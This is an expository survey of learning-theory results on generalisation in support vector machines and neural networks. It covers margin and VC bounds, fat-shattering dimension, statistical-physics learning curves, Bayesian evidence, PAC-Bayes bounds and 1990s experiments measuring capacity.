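The sum of m vectors with random signs behaves like a random walk, so its length grows only as √m. Separating the vectors with a fixed margin under every labelling would require that length to grow in proportion to m, which limits how many vectors can be separated this way. With radius R = 1 and margin γ = 0.1, the limit is 100, whether the space has 200 dimensions or infinitely many.

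Allowing boundaries that don't pass through the origin raises the limit on the VC dimension only slightly. By a theorem that Burges adapts from Vapnik, the VC dimension is then at most R²/γ², rounded up, plus one, and never more than the number of dimensions plus one. In a disc of radius 1, for example, boundaries with a margin of up to 0.75 can shatter three points, but those with a margin between 0.75 and 1 can shatter only two.

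This resolves most of the puzzle about the Gaussian kernel. Since K(x, x) = 1, the kernel maps every input to a point at distance 1 from the origin of the feature space, so R is at most 1. Points far apart in the original space map to nearly perpendicular vectors. A hyperplane can separate m perpendicular vectors of length 1 under any labelling, but with a margin of only 1/√m. For 10,000 points the margin is 0.01 and R²/γ² is 10,000, equal to the number of examples. A machine that only memorises scattered points therefore has a narrow margin, so a wide margin on many examples is a sign that the labels follow a pattern that suits the kernel.

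If R²/γ² + 1 = 101 replaces the dimension in the VC bound, the bound adds about 0.25 to the training error, given 10,000 examples and a 5% risk of failure. The true VC dimension would give a vacuous bound. In Cortes and Vapnik's account, a hard-margin SVM therefore carries out a form of structural risk minimisation.

### Counting support vectors

Another argument avoids capacity altogether. Remove one training example, retrain the machine on the rest, and test it on the example removed. Repeating this for every example gives an almost unbiased estimate of the test error. Removing an example that is not a support vector leaves the boundary unchanged, so the machine still labels that example correctly. At worst, every support vector becomes an error when removed, and so

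average test error ≤ average number of support vectors / number of training examples.

Both averages are over all training sets the source might produce, and the error is for a machine trained on one fewer example. The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound. Boser and colleagues used this argument to link the number of support vectors to an effective capacity that is usually far below the VC dimension.

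Cortes and Vapnik tested the bound on 7,300 images of digits, using polynomial kernels of degree 1 to 7. The average number of support vectors per classifier rose only from 148 at degree 3 to 190 at degree 7. They put the feature space for degree 7 at about 10¹⁶ dimensions, though counting each distinct product of pixels once gives nearer 10¹³. The bound for degree 7 is 190/7,300, or 2.6%. The measured error of any single classifier was at most 1.5%, and few other bounds from the period came so close to a measured error.

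Burges wrote that he had "yet to find a use for this bound". In many cases the test error rose when the number of support vectors fell, so the bound was a poor guide to choosing between machines. The bound also concerns averages, and the number of support vectors from one training set only estimates the average number.

Vapnik proved a related limit that depends on the margin. For separable data and boundaries through the origin, the average test error is at most the average of R²/γ² divided by the number of examples. The multipliers add up to 1/γ², and an example can become an error when removed only if its multiplier is at least 1/R², so at most R²/γ² examples can become errors this way. If R²/γ² averages 100 and there are 10,000 examples, the average error is at most 1%, far below the 25% that the VC formula adds. This is a weaker kind of guarantee, however, because an average error of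 1% still allows an error of 5% on up to one training set in five.

### A class chosen after seeing the data

The figure of 0.25 is seriously flawed because the VC bound requires a class of functions fixed before the data arrive. The class of "all boundaries that stay at least 0.1 from the training examples" depends on where those examples fall. New examples may fall inside the gap that the old ones left empty, and the counting argument does not cover them. The margin of 0.1 also depends on the data, since training found the widest margin they allowed. Chervonenkis's colleagues had made a similar mistake in 1965, when they treated a rule picked for fitting the data as if it had been chosen in advance.

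Burges, who had learned the subject from Vapnik, wrote that the original argument "is known to be flawed" and cited a discussion in Vapnik's 1995 book. Burges constructed a family of classifiers for which the argument does work. These leave unlabelled any point that falls inside the margin or outside a given ball, and every such point counts as correct. An SVM is similar but has to label those points, and labelling them all positive, or counting them all as errors, raises the VC dimension above the limit. Burges thought the comparison strongly suggested that widening the margin helps, but wrote in 1998 that "there exists no theory which shows that good generalization performance is guaranteed".

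John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony gave a valid version of the argument in *Structural Risk Minimization over Data-Dependent Hierarchies*, published in full in 1998. Their correction has two main parts.

To use a margin chosen after seeing the data, one can list possible margins in advance, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and divide the accepted risk of failure δ among them, with δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second, and so on. The chance that the bound fails for at least one margin on the list is then at most δ. After finding the margin from the data, the user can apply the bound for the next smaller value on the list.

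The other part deals with new points that fall in the gap. As in the proof of the VC bound, the argument compares the training sample with a ghost sample of the same size, but it distinguishes classifiers by their scores instead of their labels. One classifier can stand in for another if their scores differ by less than about half the margin γ on all 2m points. If a classifier gets every training example right by γ, its stand-in gets them right by about γ/2, which is accurate enough for the comparison. The number of stand-ins needed depends on R²/γ² and hardly at all on the number of dimensions.

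For a classifier that gets every training example right by a margin of at least γ, the resulting bound on test error is of the order of (R²/γ²)(log m)²/m. The bound holds for every source of data, but it is useful only when the data turn out to allow a wide margin. *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* (Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues, 2002) later extended VC theory to classes that depend on the data.

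The repair made the bounds much looser. Burges judged them much looser than the VC bounds, "which are already very loose". *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, a 2002 conference paper, reports that the constants in earlier margin bounds, where stated, were 1,000, and offers 9 or 18 instead. In the same year, Shawe-Taylor and Nello Cristianini complained of a "lack of robustness". If a bound requires every training example to clear the margin, one stray point near the boundary can spoil it.

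The unrepaired formula, the VC bound with R²/γ² in place of the dimension, could still be useful as a rule of thumb. Burges trained support vector machines with Gaussian kernels on 10,000 digit images and varied the kernel width σ. The bound was about 100 times the measured error, but both were lowest at the same width. For the digits 2 to 9, the bound was lowest at a value of σ² within a factor of two of the best one; the result for the digit 1 was inconclusive. The bound from counting support vectors was tighter but had no minimum in the range tested. Guyon and colleagues had found the same pattern with weight decay in 1992.

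A result about a much older method, the perceptron, complicates the case for maximising the margin. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron around 1960. It goes through the examples repeatedly and adjusts its weights only when it makes a mistake. Albert Novikoff proved that, if some boundary through the origin separates the examples with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most R²/γ² adjustments before it separates them too. In *From Margin To Sparsity*, Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson used this theorem to bound the perceptron's test error.

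With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 adjustments, so its final weights depend on at most 100 of the 10,000 training examples. The natural logarithm of the number of ways to choose 100 examples from 10,000 is about 557. Chervonenkis's 1963 argument, applied to these choices as a finite list of rules, limits the test error to about 6%, with a 5% chance that the bound fails. Graepel and colleagues noted the irony that their guarantee was better than those then available for the SVM. The guarantee requires a wide margin to exist, but the perceptron does not have to find it. This suggests that part of the SVM's success is due to the data and the kernel, which make a wide margin possible, rather than to the SVM's method of finding it.

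Steinwart (2001) pointed out that margin bounds are usually useful only when the margins are large, and that it was still an open question which kernels and data sources produce large margins.

### Capacity at a chosen scale

Bartlett extended the margin argument from linear classifiers to neural networks. A network trained to classify usually has a continuous output, which training pushes towards a target of +1 or −1. Bartlett noted that this tends to produce margins as a side effect. For example, if the average squared difference between output and target is 0.02, at most 8% of the examples can have outputs that fall short of 0.5 on the correct side, because each of those has a squared difference of more than 0.25.

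To use this information, Bartlett needed a version of VC dimension that depends on scale. A class of functions γ-shatters points x₁, …, x_d if there are fixed levels r₁, …, r_d such that, for every labelling of the points as plus or minus, some function in the class is at least r_i + γ at each x_i labelled plus and at most r_i − γ at each x_i labelled minus. The fat-shattering dimension, fat(γ), is the size of the largest set that the class can γ-shatter. It never increases as γ grows. For linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and inputs within R of the origin, it is at most R²/γ², by nearly the same argument as before.

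Bartlett's error bound then says the following. Fix a class of functions, a scale γ between 0 and 1, and a risk of failure δ below one half. With probability at least 1 − δ over m training examples, every function h in the class satisfies

test error < (share of training examples with yh(x) < γ) + ε,

where ε² = (2/m)[d ln(50em/d) log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ)] and d = fat(γ/16).

The first term on the right is the training error, except that it also counts correct answers as errors if their margin is below γ. A larger γ raises this term and lowers ε. In the form given here, the user must choose γ in advance. Bartlett's journal paper *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998) gives the full version, which covers every value of γ at once.

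The theorem is consistent with VC theory's lower limits on the number of examples needed. Bartlett explains that the VC bound is nearly the best possible for a learner that uses only its training error. His theorem also uses how far each output is from zero. In the hardest case for VC theory, coin tosses decide the labels of points that the class can shatter. A class with a small fat-shattering dimension cannot fit many such labels by a margin of γ, so the first term is large and the bound is weak. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how well the data suit the class, which affects the VC bound for a fixed class only through the training error.

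The theorem's constants make its bound useless at ordinary sample sizes. For the linear case with R = 1 and γ = 0.1, R²/γ² is 100, but the theorem uses γ/16 in place of γ, which multiplies the limit on d by 256, to 25,600. With ε = 0.1, the formula then requires about 3.6 billion training examples. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) later used complexity measures that can be estimated from the training data.

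### Networks with small weights

Bartlett's result about networks concerns A, a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the weights entering each unit. Consider a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and a sigmoid output, which Bartlett calls a two-layer network. Each of its n inputs lies between −B and B. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, its fat-shattering dimension is at most

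B²A⁶(log n)/γ⁴.

The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units, so a network can have any number of them as long as the sums of its weights stay below A.

The reason is similar to why an opinion poll's accuracy depends on how many people are asked, not on the size of the country. Before the final sigmoid, the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. If we pick k hidden units at random, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of their output weights, and add them up with the right signs and scaling, the typical error of this estimate is at most about A/√k, however many units the network has. About A²/γ² units are therefore enough to get within γ of the sum. At that precision, a network with a million hidden units is equivalent to a much smaller one.

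Bartlett's general theorem expresses this as a rule for adding a layer. If the layer combines bounded functions from some class using weights whose absolute values sum to at most A, then the fat-shattering dimension of the resulting class at scale γ is, up to constants and logarithms, at most A²/γ² times that of the original class at scale γ/A. Schapire and colleagues used a related argument in 1998 to explain boosting, which combines many simple classifiers by a weighted vote.

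The high powers come from applying the rule twice. The n inputs contribute only log n, and combining them in the first layer gives B²A²(log n)/γ². The second layer uses this quantity at the finer scale γ/A, where it becomes B²A⁴(log n)/γ², and multiplies it by another A²/γ² to give B²A⁶(log n)/γ⁴.

With A = 3, B = 1 and γ = 0.5, the formula gives 3⁶/0.5⁴, or about 12,000, before constants and the log factor. This figure is the same for 10 hidden units and for 10,000, although a network with 256 inputs and 10,000 hidden units has more than 2.5 million weights. However, it depends very steeply on the size of the weights. Doubling A multiplies it by 64, and A = 10 gives 16 million. The limit A = 3 is also strict, because it allows the 256 weights entering a hidden unit an average size of only about 0.012. Even then, 12,000 is more than the 7,300 digits that Cortes and Vapnik used for training.

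If only the output weights are bounded, the result is weaker, of order A²n/γ². It still does not depend on the number of hidden units, but it grows in proportion to the number of inputs, as the VC dimension of a linear classifier does. Bartlett connected such results with the intuition that a sigmoid unit with small weights stays in the nearly straight middle part of its curve, so the network behaves much like a linear one.

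The title of Bartlett's 1996 paper states that the size of the weights matters more than the size of the network, but the abstract says only that the result "may explain" how networks perform. Bartlett saw the result as support for weight decay and early stopping, because choosing the weight limit that gives the lowest bound also penalises large weights.

### Depth and training

The bound grows very quickly with the number of layers. For a network of ℓ layers, Bartlett's limit on the fat-shattering dimension is

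B²(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1))(log n)/γ^(2ℓ),

where c is a constant that the paper does not specify. Each layer can magnify small differences in the one below, so the layers below need finer and finer precision. The table takes c = 1, B = 1 and γ = 0.5 and again leaves out the log factor.

| Layers | A = 3 | A = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12,000 | 16 million |
| 3 | 34 million | 6.4 × 10¹³ |
| 4 | 8.9 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 × 10²² |
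| 5 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10³³ |

LeNet1, a digit-reading network from Bell Labs that Cortes and Vapnik compared with their own machine, already had five layers. The formula would be of no practical use for such a network unless its weights were very small. The steep growth may come from the proof, which assumes the worst case at every layer, and it does not show that deep networks generalise badly.

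The theorem also does not establish whether training produces small weights. An SVM minimises ‖w‖ by design, but plain backpropagation minimises only the error on the training examples. Caruana and colleagues compared backpropagation with conjugate gradient, but showed only which method left smaller weights. The bound depends on the actual sums of the weights and on how many examples clear the margin. These have to be measured together, because larger weights can push more examples past the margin while also raising A. Bartlett's 1996 paper contains no experiments, so it reports neither quantity for any trained network.

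## Accounts from statistical physics, Bayesian inference and description length

Vapnik's and Bartlett's bounds hold for every source of data, which is one reason they are so loose. Other researchers got more precise results by making stronger assumptions. Physicists assumed a particular distribution of inputs and a particular kind of rule to be learned. Bayesians assumed a prior distribution over the weights, and some concluded that there was no need to limit a network's size.

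### Typical learning curves

A learning curve shows how test error changes as the number of examples grows. To calculate a typical one, physicists usually imagine a "teacher" network with fixed weights that labels random inputs, and a "student" network that learns from these examples. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated training as a random process that ends at weights w with a probability proportional to exp(−E(w)/T). E is the student's error on the training examples, and T is a "temperature" that sets the amount of randomness. Near T = 0, training ends at weights chosen at random from those with the lowest training error. The same formula, with energy as E, gives the probability of each state of a magnet at temperature T, so physicists could apply their methods for studying disordered magnets to networks.

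Physicists need the average of ln Z over training sets, which is hard to calculate. Here Z is the sum of those exponentials over all possible weights. The replica method calculates the average of Zⁿ instead, as if n copies of the student had learned from the same examples, and then lets n shrink to zero. A simpler method, the annealed approximation, averages Z itself.

Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* that the test error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples when the weights vary continuously and the training error changes smoothly with them. VC theory gives the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, when the network can represent the rule that generates the examples. With discrete weights, however, they found that the test error can drop suddenly to zero.

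### The perceptron with binary weights

The simplest case is a perceptron with N inputs whose weights must each be +1 or −1. If the inputs are equally likely to point in every direction, a student with d wrong weights has a test error of (1/π) arccos(1 − 2d/N). With 100 inputs, a single wrong weight gives a test error of about 6%, so a student with a lower error must have every weight right.

There are C(100,d) students with d wrong weights, and each gets all m examples right with probability (1 − test error)ᵐ. Multiplying the two gives the average number of these students that get every example right.

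| Wrong weights | Test error | Number of such students | Survivors after 100 examples | Survivors after 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 100 | 0.14 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 14% | 75 million | 14 | 0.000003 |
| 10 | 20% | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1,900 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 25 | 33% | 2.4 × 10²³ | 600,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 50 | 50% | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 0.08 | 6 × 10⁻³² |

After 100 examples, an average of millions of wrong students still fit all of them, and most of these students have error rates of around a third. After 200 examples, the chance that any wrong student still fits is below 1 in 1,000, so a student that fits the examples is almost certainly identical to the teacher.

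Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996) made this kind of calculation rigorous in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. They proved that for large N, any student that fits more than 1.448N examples has zero test error, with a probability approaching 1. The replica method puts the drop to zero error earlier, at 1.245N. The theorem's figure is higher because it depends on the average number of students that fit the examples, and a few unlucky training sets greatly inflate that average. Computer enumeration for up to 32 inputs agreed with the lower figure, although nobody had rigorously justified the replica method.

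Chervonenkis's 1963 formula, applied to the 2¹⁰⁰ possible students, requires about 1,130 examples to rule out an error of 6% with a 5% risk of failure. It assumes that students with larger errors are as hard to eliminate as those with an error of 6%. Haussler and colleagues instead grouped the students by test error and used the correct survival probability for each group. The number of examples needed for perfect learning then grows in proportion to N, whereas VC theory gives N^1.5.

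Their method also shows how much can depend on the rule being learned. Suppose the possible rules are conjunctions, such as "x₃ and x₇ are both on", and each of 1,000 variables is on half the time. If the true rule labels every input plus, each example rules out all conjunctions containing a variable that is off. This eliminates about half the remaining variables each time, so 20 examples are nearly always enough, while the VC bound gives a figure of the order of 1,000. If the true rule labels every input minus, the error falls only gradually, even though the class of rules and the inputs are the same.

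This reconciled the two theories only in part. Haussler and colleagues' method required knowing the input distribution and covered only finite classes. In one variant, where no student could match the teacher exactly, the sudden drop in their bound disappeared once the best achievable error exceeded about 1.2%. Seung and colleagues found that the simpler approximations generally failed to predict the curve's shape when the student could not match the teacher. Real networks have continuous weights and imperfect data, so the drop explains little about them. But it does show that learning curves need not have the shape of the VC bound, as David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro's simulations also suggested.

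The restriction to binary weights causes the drop, but it does not change the VC dimension when inputs are real-valued and there is no constant term. Mertens and Engel (1996) point out in *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights* that the dimension is then N whether the weights are binary or free. For the N input vectors that each contain a single 1 and are otherwise 0, each weight decides the label of one vector, so binary weights can produce every labelling. Such inputs are exceptional, however. On random inputs, a binary perceptron can typically fit random labels for only about 0.83N examples, compared with 2N for free weights. When the inputs are also binary, the VC dimension does not always rise with the number of inputs. Mertens found in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the Ising-perceptron* that it is 7 for both seven and nine inputs.

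Physicists are still pursuing average-case theory. The review *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (2025) lists overparameterisation and generalisation among the problems they have tackled with replicas, and *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) uses a student given limited information about its teacher's architecture. Progress beyond the perceptron has been slow. According to *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025), perceptrons with continuous weights are a classic and fairly simple case, but a single hidden layer makes the analysis much harder. In *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, Ariosto (2024) obtained a bound for deep networks that depends on the size of the last layer instead of the total number of weights. It improves on earlier bounds by several orders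 of magnitude, partly because it averages over the data and considers only networks whose last layer is already optimised.

### An error peak where examples equal weights

Physicists also found that extra examples can make a learner worse. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) recount the history in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*. In 1989, Vallet and colleagues trained linear classifiers by least squares, choosing the smallest weights when many fitted equally well. The test error peaked when the number of examples equalled the number of weights. Opper and colleagues confirmed the peak mathematically in 1990 for certain very large systems.

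At the peak, usually only one setting of the weights fits every example exactly, and those weights may have to be huge to match the noise. With more weights than examples, many settings fit, and the method can pick one with small weights. A standard calculation for 100 noisy examples, with inputs drawn from a bell curve, shows that noise adds an average squared error of about 1.0 times the noise variance with 50 weights, 98 times with 98 weights, and 1.0 times with 200. The largest model also has some error that does not come from noise, because 100 examples cannot determine 200 weights.

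Robert Duin found similar curves on real data in 2000. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew wide attention to the pattern under the name "double descent" and extended it to neural networks.

The VC dimension of a linear classifier rises by one with each added weight, so it could explain the rise in error up to the peak but not the fall beyond it. Margins explain the pattern better. Loog and colleagues note that the early analyses found no peak for the perceptron with the widest margin, a close relative of the SVM, and that Duin found none for the linear SVM. Whether the peak appears therefore depends on how the learner chooses among the rules that fit the data.

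### MacKay's evidence

A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, and uses Bayes' rule to update it. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, applied this to the choice between networks. The key quantity is the "evidence", the probability that a network H would have produced the observed data D if its weights came from the prior:

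P(D|H) = ∫ P(D|w,H) P(w|H) dw.

Consider a network with one weight, equally likely beforehand to lie anywhere in a range of width Δ₀w. If the data narrow it to a range of width Δw, the evidence is roughly

(probability of the data at the best weight) × Δw/Δ₀w.

MacKay called the ratio the Occam factor. If the prior range is 10 wide and the data narrow it to 0.1, the factor is 0.01, and such a weight is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 100 times as probable. A weight that the data hardly constrain has a factor near 1 and adds almost no penalty, so the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity.

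To count how many of a model's weights the data determine, MacKay used the same sum over curvatures that Guyon and colleagues used as their effective capacity. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* showed that, under certain assumptions, the evidence includes a penalty of γ(ln(N/γ) + 1)/2, where γ is this sum and N is the number of examples. Guyon's group, starting from a quite different argument, had fitted a penalty of the same form to experimental results, and Guyon told MacKay that their constants were close to the Bayesian ones.

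MacKay tested the evidence on a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on one curve-fitting problem. The networks with the lowest training error were not the best on new data, but the evidence correlated extremely well with test error. When MacKay made all the weights decay at the same rate, which did not suit the network, the correlation became much poorer. This sensitivity to the prior is a weakness for anyone who wants a guarantee, but MacKay regarded it as a useful warning of bad assumptions. MacKay acknowledged that no theory yet connected the evidence to generalisation. Wolpert (1992), in *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, objected to the approximation, arguing that an exact formula was available and far easier to use.

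### Networks without a size limit

Radford Neal concluded that a Bayesian has no reason to keep a network small except to save computing time. *Priors for Infinite Networks* (Neal, 1994) examined how the prior changes as the number of hidden units, K, grows. If each output weight has a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior with variance proportional to 1/K, the output is a sum of many small independent contributions, and its distribution at any set of inputs approaches a joint Gaussian. Such a distribution over functions is called a Gaussian process. Adding units does not make the functions more erratic, because each unit contributes less. Neal wrote that with such priors there is "no need to limit the size of the network" to avoid overfitting, and developed the argument in the 1996 book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*.

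The VC bound leads to nearly the opposite advice, which is to favour small networks when data are scarce. Neal thought that few real problems were likely to need only a handful of hidden units, and the amount of data does not change that. Williams (1997), in *Computing with infinite networks*, wrote that choosing a network's size by the amount of training data "makes little sense to a Bayesian".

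Bartlett's bound also allows any number of hidden units, but only if the absolute values of the weights entering each unit have a limited sum. In a network with K hidden units and output weights of typical size 1/√K, this sum is about 0.8√K for the output unit, or 80 for 10,000 hidden units. The sum grows without limit as K increases, so Bartlett's theorem gives no useful guarantee for Neal's infinite networks.

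Following Neal's advice can also mean that a network needs many more examples. Winther's *Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks* compared Bayesian students learning from a teacher with 30 inputs and 5 hidden units. A student of the same size learned the teacher's nonlinear features after about 380 examples, roughly 2.5 for each weight between the inputs and the hidden units. An infinite network needs on the order of 30³ = 27,000 examples to learn features that combine three inputs. It could in principle represent the teacher, but its prior gives such solutions a vanishing probability. Winther concluded that limiting complexity can help "even in the Bayesian setting". However, the comparison favours the finite student because its prior matched the teacher exactly.

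### Short descriptions and flat minima

Another approach measures a network's complexity by the length of a message. A sender has the inputs and their correct outputs, and a receiver has only the inputs. The sender can transmit the network's weights and then its errors, and the receiver can use these to work out the outputs. If this message is shorter than one that lists the outputs directly, the network has captured a pattern in the data. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, proposed training a network to shorten the whole message. They argued that a network can avoid overfitting only if its weights contain less information than the training outputs.

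They reduced the information in the weights by adding noise to them. If the receiver expects weights from a bell curve of width 1, then sending a weight with mean μ and noise of width σ costs

ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − ½

in units of 1.44 bits. A weight of 0.5 costs about 6.1 bits if the noise must stay at 0.01, but only 0.64 bits if the network can tolerate noise of 0.5. Training under this cost therefore favours weights that do not have to be precise.

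Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the same idea a geometrical form in *Flat Minima* (1997). They argued that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to specify than a sharp one, so they looked for large regions of weight space where the error stays low. On a stock market prediction task, their method beat ordinary backpropagation, weight decay and a well-known pruning method.

More recent support comes from the binary perceptron. Finding its weights is hard in the worst case, but *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four algorithms that succeed except when there are roughly 1.0N to 1.5N examples. The replica method predicts that typical solutions are isolated, but the solutions these algorithms find tend to have more solutions nearby and to generalise better.

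Flatness alone is an unreliable measure because it depends on the units used for the weights. Measuring a weight in units a tenth as large makes its minimum look ten times as wide without changing the network. MacKay's Occam factor avoids this problem because the prior range widens by the same factor.

### A guarantee that uses a prior

Bayesian calculations of test error normally assume that the prior is right. Haussler, Kearns, Opper and Schapire studied this case and bounded the learning curve by the information that the labels provide. If a Bayesian learner thinks it will be wrong with probability p, the next label provides at least 2p bits on average. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's count of labellings limits the total information. Lines can label twenty points in at most 382 ways, so the labels provide at most log₂ 382, or about 8.6, bits. A learner with the right prior therefore makes at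 most 4.3 mistakes on average if it predicts the labels one by one.

David McAllester removed the need for the prior to be right. The argument for a list of rules, published in 1998, modifies Chervonenkis's. Instead of dividing the accepted risk of failure δ equally among the rules, it gives each rule h a share P(h)δ, where P is any prior fixed before the data arrive. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

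test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

A bad prior makes the bound weak but not false. For a rule with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which corresponds to a description 100 bits long, the added term is 0.06 with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

For networks with continuous weights, any exact setting has a prior probability of zero. McAllester's 1999 version therefore applies to a distribution Q over rules, and to a classifier that draws a fresh rule from Q for each case. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

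average test error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2) / (2m − 1)],

where KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q and measures how far Q has moved from the prior. The name "PAC-Bayes" joins Bayes to "probably approximately correct", the usual term for guarantees in Valiant's model.

Hinton and van Camp's cost for a noisy weight is this same KL quantity, so the theorem gives a guarantee for flat minima. For 100 weights with means of 0.5, a prior of width 1 and 10,000 examples, the added term is about 0.15 if the weights tolerate noise of only 0.01, and about 0.05 if they tolerate noise of 0.5. Unlike the VC bound, this bound depends on the weights that training reaches. Its usefulness for real networks depends on measured KL values, which researchers computed for deep networks only much later.

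### Which probability a guarantee concerns

Wolpert argued in a 1995 paper that VC theory, statistical physics and Bayesian inference answer different questions. VC theory holds the source of data fixed, lets the training set vary, and puts an upper limit on the chance that training and test error differ widely. Physicists also let the training set vary, but calculate the average test error. Bayesians hold the observed training set fixed and calculate the probability of each possible test error. Someone who has just trained a network and seen a low training error usually wants the Bayesian answer, and Wolpert objected to presenting VC results as if they supplied it.

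Suppose someone tries one fixed rule on 1,000 unrelated problems, and it works on only one of them. On each of the others, it has a 1% chance of fitting the training examples by luck. About ten of the eleven good fits will then be misleading, even though the guarantee that a misleading fit has a probability of at most 1% holds on every problem.

Learning theorists usually reply that the Bayesian answer depends on how often the rule works, which nobody knows and which is set here at one problem in 1,000. The guarantee doesn't depend on that frequency, and anyone who relies on the guarantee will see misleading fits on at most about 1% of problems in the long run. Both positions are correct, but how far to trust a good fit does depend on how often the rule suits the problems it is applied to. If it worked on half of the 1,000 problems, there would be about 500 genuine fits and only five misleading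 ones.

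## Experiments of the 1990s that tested the theory

How far to trust a guarantee depends partly on what ordinary problems are like, and a proof that covers every source of data cannot show that. From 1990 onward, researchers investigated the question with experiments. They measured how fast test error falls as the number of examples grows, tried to measure capacity, and trained classifiers far larger than their problems seemed to need.

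### Learning curves on simple targets

For a network that fits all its training examples, the VC bound on test error falls roughly as h/m, so doubling the number of examples about halves it. In 1988 Subutai Ahmad and Gerald Tesauro found a case in which the error instead fell exponentially, halving each time a fixed number of examples was added. Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, looked for the conditions that produce each pattern.

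The experiments used four target functions. "Majority" is true when more than half of 50 binary inputs are on. "Threshold" is true when 50 real numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 25. A network without hidden units can represent either. The other two targets apply the same tests to 25 inputs and add a binary input that can reverse the answer, so the network needs hidden units.

In each run, Cohn and Tesauro drew m random examples, trained a network by backpropagation until every output came close enough to its target, and tested it on 2,048 new examples. They averaged over 20 runs for each sample size on the simple target functions and up to 40 on the harder ones. They discarded any run that had not succeeded after 50,000 passes through the data.

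| Target | Inputs | Hidden units | Largest m | Runs discarded | Better-fitting curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50 | 0 | 500 | 3.8% | Exponential |
| Threshold | 50 | 0 | 500 | 7.7% | 1/m |
| Majority, reversible | 26 | 3 | 1,000 | 13% | Exponential, less certain |
| Threshold, reversible | 26 | 3 | 1,000 | 6% | 1/m |

To choose between the curves, they plotted the data so that one law or the other would give a straight line. They also generated artificial data from each fitted curve, with as much noise as the real measurements, to see how straight the line should be. On the majority target, the exponential law fitted the real data better than it fitted 40% of its artificial sets, compared with only 6% for the 1/m law. On the threshold target, the figures were 14% for the exponential law and 40% for the 1/m law. This check was inconclusive for the reversible majority target,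 although the exponential law gave a visibly straighter line.

The majority and threshold tasks used the same network and training method and had the same VC dimension, 51, but their learning curves had different shapes, so VC dimension cannot determine the shape. The curves probably differed because majority has binary inputs, which add up to a whole number, so no input is closer than half a unit to the boundary. The real-valued inputs of the threshold task can fall arbitrarily close to the boundary, and the network needs increasingly precise weights to label those inputs correctly.

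All four curves lay below the theoretical limits, but on the real-valued targets the error stayed within a small constant factor of the tighter of the two limits plotted. Cohn and Tesauro concluded that worst-case bounds "may be more relevant to expected performance than has been previously realized". The comparison needs some care because the tighter limit applies to an ideal Bayesian learner, and nobody had shown that backpropagation behaves like one.

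Physicists had predicted that an exponential learning curve would appear if no network in the class had an error between zero and some small value. Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, found exponential curves but no evidence of such a gap, so a gap was apparently not the cause, at least in networks trained by backpropagation.

These problems had evenly spread inputs, no noise, and targets that the network could represent exactly. Nearly all the measurements used more examples than the network had weights. The network with three hidden units had 85 weights, and Cohn and Tesauro fitted its curves only for samples of 200 or more examples. Their results therefore help show how loose the VC bound is when it should work, but provide very little evidence about networks with more weights than examples.

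Textbooks soon included the findings. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) told engineers that average behaviour is often better than the VC bounds, and that the theory's main value for design is the general lesson that training error becomes a good predictor of error on new data when there are many examples. *On the Practical Applicability of VC-Dimension Bounds* (1995) called the early sample-size predictions "rather impractical" and tested newer ones that took the training algorithm into account.

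### Measuring capacity instead of calculating it

Part of the bounds' looseness might have come from using the wrong value for the VC dimension, h. Nobody could calculate h exactly for most networks, and training might explore only part of the class of functions. Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994) proposed measuring h experimentally in *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*.

*Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011) describes the procedure. The experimenter takes two sets of n labelled examples and looks for the rule whose error rates on them differ most. Only a rich class of rules contains one that gets one set entirely right and the other entirely wrong. An ordinary training program can do the search if the experimenter flips every label in the second set, merges the two sets, and trains a classifier on the result. If the classifier errs on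 a share E of the merged set, its error rates on the two original sets differ by 1 − 2E.

The experimenter repeats this many times at several values of n and averages the gaps. The theory suggests that the average gap depends only on the ratio τ = n/h. For τ of at least 0.5, Vapnik, Levin and LeCun used the curve

Φ(τ) = 0.16 · (ln 2τ + 1)/(τ − 0.149) · [1 + √(1 + 1.2(τ − 0.149)/(ln 2τ + 1))].

The estimate of h is the value that brings this curve closest to the measured gaps.

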